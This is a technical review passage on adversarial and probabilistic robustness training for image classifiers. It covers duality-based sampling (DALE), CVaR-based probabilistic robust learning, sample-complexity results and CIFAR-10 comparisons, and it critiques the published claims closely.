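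The budget also limits the loss rather than the error rate. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the network assigns its true class a probability of at most one half. A budget of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that the network misclassifies at most 72% of clean images, although the network trained with that budget misclassified 14% of test images.

### Assumptions that are hard to check

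Strict feasibility is easy to establish because ordinary training usually produces a network well below the budget. Richness is harder to establish. A larger network could run two smaller ones and average their outputs, but nobody knows α for a fixed architecture. The loss must also be bounded and have a finite M, and cross-entropy meets both conditions only if the probabilities have a floor. With a floor of 0.01, the loss is at most 4.6 and M is 100, so Mα is below 0.1 only if α is below 0.001.

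Uniform convergence of the robust loss is the most doubtful assumption. Robey and colleagues noted that classical results establish uniform convergence for the clean loss of deep networks but not for the robust loss, though they cited growing evidence that it holds there too. Even for the clean loss, these results can require a very large number of examples. In Chamon and Ribeiro's formula, that number is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the complexity of the class, ε is the accuracy wanted and δ is the chance of failure. If d is 11 million, about the number of weights in an 18-layer network, and ε = 0.1, the fraction exceeds a billion, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

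Yang and colleagues measured a gap of about 50 points between training and test accuracy under PGD, which supports the same conclusion. A uniform bound must also hold for their network, so ζ_A, in terms of classification error, would have to be about 0.5 for any class containing that network. Robust error lies between 0 and 1, so a bound that loose barely constrains it.

A developer can check the clean constraint without relying on uniform convergence by testing the finished network on new images. If the loss is capped at 4.6, the true average exceeds the average over 10,000 new images by more than 0.07 with probability at most 1%. Adversarial risk is harder to test because an upper bound on it requires a certificate.

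## Adversarial training as a semi-infinite program

The guarantees for training with a clean-loss budget assume that the learner can compute the largest loss over Δ for every image, but PGD finds only a lower bound on that loss. Robey and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying duality a second time, to the maximum. They concluded that training can use samples from a suitable distribution over perturbations instead of the worst perturbation.

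### One constraint for every perturbation

Fix the network and one labelled image, and write ℓ(δ) for the loss at x + δ. The largest loss is the smallest number t that no perturbation exceeds:

min t subject to ℓ(δ) ≤ t for every δ in Δ

This is a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many unknowns (here only t) and infinitely many constraints. Each image has its own t, and adversarial training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average t.

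Three perturbations with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are enough to show what duality does. Giving each constraint a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 produces the Lagrangian

t + λ₁(0.2 − t) + λ₂(0.5 − t) + λ₃(0.9 − t)

If the weights don't add up to 1, some choice of t makes this expression arbitrarily negative. If they do, t cancels and leaves 0.2λ₁ + 0.5λ₂ + 0.9λ₃, which is the average loss of a perturbation drawn with probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The dual problem maximizes this average over the weights. The maximum is 0.9, with all the weight on the third perturbation.

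When Δ is continuous, the weights become a probability density λ(δ), and the dual problem is

max_λ ∫ λ(δ) ℓ(δ) dδ

The problem with a clean-loss budget can have a duality gap because the network is nonconvex in its weights. Here the weights are fixed and the program is linear in t. Linear programs with infinitely many constraints can still have gaps, but this one has none if the loss is continuous and Δ is a ball. In that case, a density concentrated closely enough around the worst perturbation has an average loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, and no density's average can exceed the maximum.

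Any fixed λ therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and several older training methods correspond to particular choices of λ. Training on images with random noise corresponds to a uniform or Gaussian λ, although Gaussian noise sometimes falls outside Δ. Cutout, which blanks out random patches of an image, corresponds to a distribution over patches. These methods use the same λ for every network, whereas the dual problem fits λ to the current network and to each image.

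### The truncated loss

To derive a formula for λ, Robey and colleagues limited how concentrated it could be. They maximized the average loss subject to ∫λ = 1 and a bound on the squared L2 norm, ∫λ² ≤ B. This norm is smallest when λ is uniform and grows without limit as λ narrows to a point.

With multipliers μ and γ/2 for the two constraints, the best density at each δ maximizes

ℓ(δ)λ − μλ − (γ/2)λ²

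over λ ≥ 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(δ) − μ) / γ

Perturbations with a loss below μ get no density, and the others get density proportional to the amount by which their loss exceeds μ. The constant γ makes the density integrate to 1.

Suppose that Δ is one-dimensional and that the loss rises linearly from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, so that ℓ = u, where u is the position between the two ends. Sampling in proportion to the loss corresponds to μ = 0 and gives a density of 2u, so the average loss is ∫₀¹ 2u² du = 2/3. For any μ from 0 up to 1, the average is (2 + μ)/3.

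| Distribution | Average loss | ∫λ² |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| In proportion to the loss (μ = 0) | 0.667 | 1.3 |
| Truncated at μ = 0.5 | 0.833 | 2.7 |
| Truncated at μ = 0.9 | 0.967 | 13.3 |
| Truncated at μ = 0.99 | 0.997 | 133.3 |
| Worst point only | 1.000 | infinite |

From the second row on, the gap between the average and the maximum is 4/(9B), so reducing it to a tenth requires a B ten times larger.

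### Whether λ has to find the worst point

Robey and colleagues stated the formula as a solution of the original problem, which has no bound B. Their proof starts from an optimal λ and, since ∫λ² is finite, chooses a B at least that large. This assumes that an optimal density exists, but none does in the linear example, because every density gives some weight to losses below 1 and a narrower density always does better. The formula does solve the problem in which the L2 norm of λ is bounded. For a loss like this one, the average loss under the formula's density reaches the maximum only in the limit, as B grows and γ shrinks to zero.

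Moro and Chamon (2024) later restate the result more carefully in *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*. They claim only that, for any positive error, some truncation level below the maximum brings the average within that error of the maximum.

The original statement does hold for losses that reach their maximum on a set of positive volume. The 0-1 error, for example, equals 1 on every perturbation that the network misclassifies. If those perturbations have positive volume, sampling uniformly from them gives an average error of exactly 1, and the formula produces this distribution even with μ = 0. Cross-entropy usually doesn't reach its maximum on such a set.

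The claim that training doesn't need the worst perturbation holds only in a weaker form. If the average loss is within 0.01 of the maximum, at most a tenth of the samples can have a loss more than 0.1 below the maximum. So λ can spread over several distant perturbations, but nearly all of them must be about as damaging as the worst one, and they are not obviously easier to find.

An approximate λ is good enough for training. If the average loss under λ is within 0.01 of the maximum for every network, the network that minimizes this average has an adversarial risk at most 0.01 above the lowest possible.

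### Langevin sampling

The right values of μ and γ are unknown in practice, and truncated densities are hard to sample from in high dimensions. Robey and colleagues therefore set μ = 0 and sampled in proportion to the loss, a choice they described as over-smoothed.

For images, sampling in proportion to the loss can give a much worse result than the 2/3 in the linear example. Suppose the perturbations fill a cube with d = 3,072 dimensions and the loss is the average of the d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The maximum is again 1 and uniform sampling again gives 0.5. Sampling in proportion to the loss gives 1/2 + 1/(6d), or 0.50005. Almost all of the cube has a loss near 0.5, and perturbations with a loss near 1 are so rare that doubling their density barely changes the average, so even an accurate sampler for this distribution would be little better than random noise.

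Langevin sampling draws from a density p by repeating the step

δ ← δ + η∇log p(δ) + √(2η) · ξ

where ξ is Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls δ towards regions of high density and the noise pushes it around. After many small steps, the time spent in each region is roughly proportional to the region's probability. The step uses only the gradient of log p, so the unknown constant that normalizes p drops out. Multiplying the variance of the noise by a temperature T changes the target from ℓ to ℓ^(1/T). In the one-dimensional example, the average loss is then (1 + T)/(1 + 2T), which is 0.667 for T = 1 and 0.990 for T = 0.01. Lowering the temperature thus does much the same job as raising μ.

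The version for images uses noise ξ from a Laplace distribution and keeps only the sign of each coordinate:

δ ← Π_Δ[ δ + η · sign(∇_δ log ℓ(δ) + √(2ηT) · ξ) ]

The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so the two gradients have the same signs. With T = 0 and cross-entropy loss, this step is the PGD step, and a single step of size ε from the clean image is FGSM.

Because of the sign function, the noise matters only when it reverses a coordinate's direction. For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the noise coefficient √(2ηT) to 10⁻⁴. A coordinate whose gradient is 10⁻⁴ then moves the wrong way 18% of the time, while one whose gradient is 0.01 almost never does. They tried coefficients from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, and robust accuracy began to fall above 10⁻⁴. The best setting was therefore close to PGD and far from sampling in proportion to the loss. They didn't report a run without noise,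 which would have shown whether the noise helped.

The convergence theory doesn't fill this gap. Robey and colleagues cite a convergence result for Langevin sampling that requires the logarithm of the density to be concave in δ. In that case the loss has no separate peaks, and gradient ascent would find the maximum anyway. A deep network's output generally has many peaks as a function of its input, yet they give the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example of a log-concave density.

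### The DALE algorithm

Robey and colleagues combined this sampler with the dual update for the clean-loss budget and called the result DALE, for dual adversarial learning. It starts with ν = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and set each image's perturbation δ to zero.
2. Repeat L times: compute the gradient of the logarithm of the perturbation loss, add noise, move each coordinate by η in the direction of the resulting sign, and project back onto Δ.
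3. Take one gradient step on the weights θ to lower the robust loss at x + δ plus ν times the clean loss at x, averaged over the batch.
4. After the last batch, apply the dual update to ν, using the average clean loss over the whole training set.

The algorithm uses one perturbation per image to approximate the average over λ. It also allows the clean, perturbation and robust losses to differ. On CIFAR-10, the clean loss was cross-entropy, and the other two were the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Robey and colleagues described it as the loss TRADES uses to search for perturbations, so it compares the predictions at x and x + δ.

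With that choice, the constraint also has to rule out useless classifiers. A network that gives every image the same ten probabilities has a KL divergence of zero, so minimizing the robust term alone could produce one. The clean loss is the only term that uses the labels, and a budget below ln 10, or about 2.30, excludes such a network because its average cross-entropy on CIFAR-10's balanced classes can't be lower than that. In the original problem, the adversarial risk also uses the labels, so the budget only limits how much clean accuracy the network gives up.

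The published steps also leave unclear how to initialize δ and how often to update ν. At δ = 0 the KL divergence is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so a working program has to start slightly away from zero. The dual step size for CIFAR-10 was 0.001, so with one update per pass, a clean loss 1.5 above the budget would raise ν by only 0.0015. Yet Robey and colleagues described a run in which the rising ν enforced the constraint after several passes. Their program probably updated ν much more often, perhaps after every batch.

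### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. They reran the competing methods with adapted versions of the original code. Each iterative method in the table used ten attack steps per batch during training. They tested the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Seconds per pass |
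|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% | 314 |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 421 |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| DALE, c = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

With c = 0.8, DALE was better than PGD training, TRADES and MART on both measures. It took as long as TRADES and nearly 50% longer than PGD training. Some of that time may be unnecessary, since with c = 1.0, cutting the sampling steps from ten to three raised DALE's clean accuracy from 82.2% to 84.0% and lowered its accuracy under PGD attack from 51.2% to 50.2%. PGD training with three steps reached only 41.5% under attack.

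The clean accuracy for c = 0.8 is uncertain. A second table, which varies the budget from 0.1 to 1.1, gives 83.8% instead of 85.0%, though the two tables agree on the accuracy under both attacks. If 83.8% is correct, DALE at c = 0.8 only ties with PGD training on clean images. The main claim, that DALE alone exceeds 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, doesn't depend on this figure, because c = 0.7 gives 85.3% and 50.3%.

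Very tight budgets leave almost no robustness. At c = 0.1, the network classified 93.0% of clean images correctly but only 1.5% under PGD. At c = 0.3, it classified 88.7% and 31.2% correctly. For the larger ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD peaked at 52.0% with c = 0.6, where clean accuracy was 86.1%. Loosening the budget further to c = 1.1 reduced accuracy to 49.9% under PGD and 80.4% on clean images.

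The differences between methods are small compared with the uncertainty in the tests. Accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and Robey and colleagues didn't report repeated training runs. They chose the settings by accuracy under PGD on held-out images and, according to Robey's thesis, kept the best checkpoint from each run by the same measure. This selection can favor networks that happen to resist PGD specifically.

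The appendix contains no attack stronger than 20-step PGD, although AutoAttack was available by then, so the robust accuracies are upper bounds. If a stronger attack lowered DALE's accuracy by even 2 points but left its competitors' unchanged, DALE would fall behind TRADES and MART at c = 0.8. No independent AutoAttack result for DALE seems to have appeared since. Robey's thesis repeats the experiments and makes a more modest claim, that DALE performs similarly to the best existing methods and sometimes outperforms them.

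Robey and colleagues offered one other piece of evidence that the sampler finds stronger perturbations. They projected perturbations of MNIST images onto the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less along the second direction, relative to the first, than those from FGSM and PGD did. But this measures the direction of the perturbations, not how much they increase the loss. A direct test would compare the losses that PGD and the sampler reach on the same network.

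### How much the dual update adds

The runs with a fixed ν skip step 4. The table compares them with updated runs of similar clean accuracy:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 0.3 | 86.3% | 48.2% |
| Updated ν, c = 0.4 | 86.4% | 44.3% |
| Updated ν, c = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Updated ν, c = 0.6 | 85.6% | 49.0% |

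At a clean accuracy of 86.4%, the fixed weight was 5.2 points more robust than the updated one. A fixed weight of 0.2 beat all three updated runs in the table on both clean accuracy and robustness. A fixed weight of 0.1 did too, except that it only matched the clean accuracy of the run at c = 0.4. DALE with an updated ν was more robust only at looser budgets, where its clean accuracy was lower and an untested fixed weight below 0.1 might have matched it. The evidence supports using the dual update to choose the weight, but doesn't show that it adds robustness.

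The same experiment raises a question about the comparison with TRADES, which minimizes the clean cross-entropy plus β times a KL term, with β = 6 here. If DALE's robust term has the same form, a fixed ν gives the same balance as β = 1/ν, so β = 6 corresponds to ν ≈ 0.17. The DALE runs at ν = 0.1 and 0.2, on either side of this value, had accuracy under PGD within 0.3 points of the 49.6% for TRADES, but their clean accuracy was about 6 points higher.

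Two nearly identical objectives should not give such different results. The scale of the loss may be one cause. At the same balance, the TRADES loss is six times as large as DALE's, which makes each gradient step larger and weakens weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The noise or other details of the programs could also contribute. Whatever the cause, most of DALE's advantage over TRADES in clean accuracy appeared even without the dual update.

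### Sampling for differential equations

Moro and Chamon applied the truncated-loss idea to a problem with far fewer dimensions. A neural network can approximate the solution of a differential equation if training penalizes violations of the equation at sampled points in space and time. The usual method samples the points uniformly and sums the penalties with fixed weights. But the equation has to hold everywhere, so Moro and Chamon limited the worst violation and replaced the maximum with an average over a distribution of points.

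They too set the truncation level to zero, sampling points in proportion to the squared violation. Their sampler, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a random move and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the densities at the proposed and current points. DALE's sampler lacks this acceptance step, which corrects the bias of a plain Langevin sampler. Because the problems have only one or two dimensions of space and one of time, sampling in proportion to the violation can also shift many more points towards the worst regions than it could for an image.

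For an equation describing a quantity carried along at a speed of 50, the average error was 56.5% with uniform sampling, 29.0% with an existing adaptive method and 3.74% with the paper's method. On one easier problem, the paper's method had a higher error than uniform sampling, 1.82% compared with 0.745%. It needed about five times as much computation to solve a single equation. It was more efficient for a family of equations with speeds from 1 to 30, where the usual method had to evaluate the equation six times as often per pass to reach a similar error. The sampler concentrated on early times at first and on higher speeds later, though nobody programmed that order. The methods differ in both the sampling and the weighting of the penalties, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the sampling alone.

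## Probabilistic robustness: tolerating a small share of perturbations

DALE samples perturbations to approximate the worst one, so its objective is still adversarial risk. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey and colleagues changed the objective to require that a classifier be right on most perturbations of an input rather than all of them. Operations researchers and control engineers had long used similar constraints, which must hold only with a stated probability. The approach makes sense if rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, and the paper cited evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume.

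### A threshold for each input

The definition needs a distribution r over Δ, such as the uniform distribution, and a tolerance ρ. For a classifier h and an input x with label y, let s be the share of perturbations that h misclassifies:

s = P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ drawn from r

The probabilistic loss is 1 if s > ρ and 0 otherwise, and the probabilistic risk is its average over the data. With ρ = 1%, an input with s = 0.5% counts as a success, while inputs with s = 2% and s = 100% both count as failures.

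Because the threshold applies to each input separately, the probabilistic risk can differ greatly from the average of s. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 1% of the perturbations of every image, while classifier B misclassifies every perturbation of 1% of the images and no perturbations of the rest. The average of s is 1% for both. With ρ = 2%, A has a probabilistic risk of 0 and B has a risk of 1%. With ρ = 0.5%, A's risk is 100% and B's is still 1%.

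For losses such as cross-entropy, Robey and colleagues replaced the maximum over Δ with the ρ-essential supremum. This is the smallest number u that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations:

min u subject to P[ ℓ(δ) > u ] ≤ ρ

The semi-infinite program behind DALE had the same form, but its constraint had to hold for every δ. The ρ-essential supremum is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the loss, which financial analysts call the value at risk. For the 0-1 error, this quantile equals the probabilistic loss. At ρ = 0, it excludes only sets of perturbations with zero probability, such as a single point, so it can be slightly weaker than the true maximum.

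### Other objectives between the average and the worst case

Two earlier proposals also lie between average and worst-case loss. Leslie Rice and colleagues used the Lq norm, (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q), which is the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the essential supremum as q grows. Tian Li and colleagues used a tilted loss, (1/t) · ln E[e^(tℓ)], which approaches the average loss as t falls to 0 and the essential supremum as t grows.

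To compare them, suppose that the loss is 5 on a small harmful share of perturbations and 0.1 on all the others:

| Objective | 0.5% harmful | 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| Lq norm, q = 10 | 2.94 | 3.38 |
| ρ-essential supremum, ρ = 1% | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| Worst-case loss | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Only the ρ-essential supremum has a parameter that corresponds directly to a share of perturbations. Setting q = 10 in the Lq norm or t = 1 in the tilted loss doesn't tell the user how many perturbations a classifier may get wrong. Robey and colleagues also objected that the Lq norm is hard to compute during training and that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable for large t.

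They stated that ρ = 1/2 gives the average loss when r is symmetric, like the uniform distribution. This is not true in general, because ρ = 1/2 gives the median loss, and symmetric perturbations can have very asymmetric losses. In both columns of the table, the median loss is 0.10, which is below the average.

### Measuring rare failures in a trained network

Formal verification checks whether any harmful perturbation exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already replaced that check with an estimate of how likely a random perturbation is to be harmful. They measured trained networks and did not propose a training objective or a loss with a tolerance for each input. They also compared the network's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the original input, not with the true label, so a network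 that is consistently wrong about an image counts as robust on that image.

Plain sampling rarely finds an event with a probability of one in a billion. Webb and colleagues used adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method draws 10,000 perturbations and keeps the 10% that come closest to causing an error. It then copies these and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy further from an error than the furthest perturbation it kept. Each round reaches an event ten times as rare, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six rounds.

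They tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods could check all 500 properties specified for this network, and 172 had violations. Multi-level splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes and missed eight.

Other papers compute these probabilities differently or use "probabilistic robustness" to mean something else. *PROVEN* (2018) uses existing worst-case bounds to certify the probability that a prediction stays the same under random noise. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term for a guarantee about random pairs of nearby inputs. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use it for the share of perturbations that are harmless, without setting a tolerance threshold. A score of 95% in their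 sense means that, on average, 95% of perturbations are harmless, while for Robey and colleagues it means that 95% of inputs meet the tolerance.

### Why the trade-off shrinks for Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues applied their definition to two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, with the perturbation r uniform on the ℓ2 ball of radius ε. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the perturbations that push a nearby, correctly classified input across it form a cap of the ball. The cap shrinks as the input's distance from the boundary grows. Let v_ρ be the distance at which the cap contains a share ρ of the ball. For ρ up to 1/2, an input fails exactly when it is on the wrong side of the boundary or closer to it than v_ρ.

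The worst-case problem has the same form, with ε in place of v_ρ, so the best linear classifier for the probabilistic problem has its threshold at q/(2(‖μ‖ − v_ρ)), where q is again the log ratio of the class shares.

In high dimensions v_ρ is much smaller than ε. Nearly all the volume of the ball lies close to its surface, so a random perturbation has a length close to ε, but that length is spread over d coordinates. Its component in any fixed direction is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation ε/√d, which gives

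v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

For ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, v_ρ = 2.33ε/55.4 = 0.042ε. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can move the input towards it by ε. A random perturbation rarely points at the boundary, and 99% of them move the input towards it by less than 0.042ε. The table gives v_ρ/ε for three common image sizes:

| Tolerance ρ | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
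|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.0060 |
| One in a million | 0.17 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the earlier example, with a 90/10 class split, ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the lowest possible clean error was 1.22% and the lowest robust error was 3.37%. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, v_ρ is 0.021 and the lowest probabilistic risk of a linear classifier is 1.28%. The classifier that achieves this risk still has a clean error of 1.22%, to two decimal places.

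For small v_ρ, the gap between the lowest probabilistic risk and the lowest clean risk is roughly proportional to v_ρ. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any fixed ρ with 0 < ρ ≤ 1/2. At ρ = 0 the cap must be empty, so v_ρ = ε in every dimension and the gap does not shrink as d grows.

The same thing happens in linear regression. With σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the worst perturbations raise the risk of the true coefficients θ₀ from 1.00 to 2.05. In 3,072 dimensions with a tolerance of 1%, the risk is about 1.03. The published formula uses the signed prediction error instead of the absolute value, so it wrongly lets perturbations reduce the loss when that error is negative. Correcting this does not affect the 1/√d rate.

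These results assume that ε and ‖μ‖ stay fixed as d grows, and the classification result covers only linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier can misclassify the clean input and still have zero probabilistic loss on it, if it errs on a small enough share of nearby perturbations.

The geometry also depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, tolerating a small share of perturbations helps much only if the classifier spreads its weight over many inputs. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 raises the sum by 0.96, while 99% of uniformly random ones raise it by less than 0.023. If all the weight is on a single input, the 99th percentile of the increase is 98% of the maximum, so tolerating 1% of perturbations barely helps.

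### What the sample-complexity result says

Robey and colleagues also compared how many samples the different objectives require. Their proposition assumes the 0-1 error and a distribution r that has a density and covers all of Δ. For every ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there exists a class of classifiers for which estimating the lowest risk to within a, with high probability, takes a number of samples of order

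log₂(1/ρ₀)/a² if ρ = 0

1/a² if ρ₀ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − ρ₀

Ordinary learning over the same class also takes on the order of 1/a² samples. The class depends on ρ₀, and the proposition does not establish such a gap for other classes.

The proof constructs the class from m inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For ρ₀ = 0.01, m is 8. Each classifier has its own code of m binary digits. If digit i is 1, the classifier makes errors in a region of ball i that is reserved for its code and fills at most a share ρ₀/m of the ball. Under worst-case loss, errors in one such region make the input fail, so the 2^m classifiers produce every possible pattern of failures on the m inputs, and the learner needs more samples as m grows.

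With a tolerance of at least ρ₀, none of these regions counts. For uniform perturbations and ρ below 1 − ρ₀, every classifier in the class then has the same loss on every labelled input, so no learning is needed to choose among them. The gap is also modest for ordinary tolerances, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only 6.6 for ρ₀ = 1% and 20 for one in a million, although Robey and colleagues described the sample complexity as potentially "exponentially lower" than that of adversarial training.

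A small change to the construction reverses the result. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) gave every classifier an additional error region that fills exactly a share ρ of each ball. The tiny regions then push the total above the tolerance, so the loss counts them again. For every ρ that is at least 0 and below 1, this yields a class that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic loss, however many samples it has. A proper learner must return a member of the class, as someone training a fixed network architecture does.

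Raman and colleagues also found a way around this obstacle. Suppose the learner is judged at a tolerance of 2% but compared with the best classifier at a stricter tolerance of 1%. Minimizing the probabilistic risk at 1% on the sample then works for every class with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). Their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the difference between the tolerances, so a difference of one percentage point contributes a factor of 10,000.

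### From a quantile to an average over the tail

The ρ-essential supremum is hard to minimize by gradient descent. For the 0-1 error, it is a step function of s, the share of perturbations that cause an error, so if ρ = 1%, reducing s from 40% to 2% doesn't lower it. Robey and colleagues therefore minimized the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. CVaR is never below the ρ-essential supremum, because every loss in that worst share is at least as large as the ρ-essential supremum. Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro had shown that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound.

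Computing CVaR does not require finding the worst perturbations first, because it equals

min_α { α + E[ max(0, ℓ(δ) − α) ] / ρ }

As α rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second falls at rate P[ℓ > α]/ρ. For a continuous loss, the two rates are equal when a share ρ of perturbations have losses above α, so the best α is the ρ-essential supremum. At that α, the second term is the average amount by which losses in the worst share ρ exceed α, so the two terms add up to the average loss in that share. One formula in the paper gives this quantile as F⁻¹(ρ), where F is the cumulative distribution of the loss, but under the paper's definition it is F⁻¹(1 − ρ).

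Take ρ = 1% and an input that the classifier misclassifies on 0.5% of perturbations. The probabilistic loss is 0. For α between 0 and 1, the expression for CVaR is

α + 0.005 · (1 − α)/0.01 = 0.5 + 0.5α

The expression is lowest at α = 0, where it equals 0.5, and a negative α makes it larger. The definition gives the same answer, because half of the worst 1% of perturbations cause an error. In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) give the general rule that CVaR for the 0-1 error equals s/ρ, up to a maximum of 1.

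CVaR therefore penalizes an input even when it meets the tolerance, so it can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from probabilistic risk. If one classifier has s = 0.5% on every input, its probabilistic risk is 0 and its CVaR risk is 0.5. If another fails completely on 40% of inputs and never on the rest, both of its risks are 0.4. Minimizing CVaR favors the second classifier, although the first meets the tolerance on every input.

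In return, CVaR has better mathematical properties. At ρ = 1 it equals the average loss. Bungert and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the lowest CVaR risk for the 0-1 error approaches the lowest adversarial risk as ρ approaches 0. Raman and colleagues proved that minimizing s/ρ, capped at 1, on a sample is enough to learn any class with a finite VC dimension under this relaxed loss. The relaxation is therefore learnable in cases where the original loss is not, but the result is for the 0-1 error, and training uses cross-entropy.

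### The training algorithm

The algorithm gives each image its own α and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images.
2. Repeat T times: draw M perturbations of each image from r, find the fraction p whose loss is at least α, and subtract η_α(1 − p/ρ) from α.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights θ to lower the average of max(0, ℓ − α)/ρ over all the images and perturbations.

Only perturbations with a loss above α affect the weights. Unlike PGD's search, the inner problem is convex for any network and has only one unknown per image.

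The tail is difficult to sample. Robey and colleagues used M = 20 perturbations and a step size of η_α = 1. With ρ = 0.01, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 perturbations belongs to the worst 1%. α falls by 1 if no loss reaches it and rises by 4 if one does. These changes are large compared with the cross-entropy, which is only 2.30 when the true class has a probability of 0.1.

Robey and colleagues found that larger values of ρ in training tended to give more probabilistic robustness, and suggested that training was unstable for small values. They tried values up to 4, although a share cannot exceed 1. For ρ above 1, the expression for CVaR has no minimum, and α falls at every step. Once α is below every loss, the algorithm amounts to ordinary training on randomly perturbed images, with the gradient divided by ρ. The ρ used in training is therefore a tuning parameter and need not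 equal the tolerance the classifier has to meet.

The paper also describes the method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. With M = 20 and T = 10, however, the published algorithm runs the network 200 times per image to set α, then needs up to 20 forward and backward passes to update the weights. Ten-step PGD training takes 11 forward and backward passes per image. The random perturbations can run in parallel, unlike PGD steps, but the method needs less total computation only when M and T are much smaller.

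### What the sampling distribution assumes

Probabilistic robustness depends on r as much as on ρ. It assumes that perturbations arise independently of the network's weaknesses, which is reasonable for noise, wear and chance variation. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives sensor noise, background vibration, temperature drift and motion blur as examples. Webb and colleagues warned that their measure may not be suitable when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest harmful perturbation can then matter more than how common such perturbations are. An attacker with access to gradients doesn't draw perturbations from r, so a small s offers little protection.

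Even an attacker who only guesses can find a harmful perturbation by trying repeatedly. If 0.5% of perturbations are harmful, the attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 1,000. Errors also accumulate without an attacker. At the same 0.5% rate, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second with fresh noise in each would produce an error about every 7 seconds. This may be harmless if the system combines many frames but dangerous if it acts on each one, so a suitable ρ depends on how often the system draws a new perturbation.

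The factor of 0.042 also depends on the noise being uniform in a ball, with no preferred direction, but temperature drift or vibration can change many pixels together. If the noise were uniform in a ball of radius ε with only ten dimensions, and the boundary lay in one of those directions, the effective radius at ρ = 1% would be 0.63ε, and the trade-off with clean accuracy would be much closer to the worst case. Some noise also depends on the input. For example, it may be stronger in dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on an object's speed.

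Developers rarely know the true distribution of perturbations. The benchmark *PRBench* (2025) compares models under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, but Wang and colleagues describe the usual choices as illustrative. They proposed measuring the share of harmless perturbations under the least favorable distribution in a chosen set, such as all the noise that a sensor might produce. This share is no higher than the share under any single distribution in the set, and no lower than robust accuracy against the worst perturbation. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, the measure becomes adversarial robustness again, so someone still has to decide which kinds of noise are realistic.

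## Objections to probabilistic robustness and tests of it

Robey and colleagues tested CVaR training under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They scored each 18-layer network by the share of test images for which it correctly classified at least 99% of randomly perturbed copies. CVaR training scored highest but left the network with almost no accuracy under adversarial attack. Later papers objected to the definition of the probabilistic loss and disputed the comparison with adversarial training.

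### Results on CIFAR-10

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
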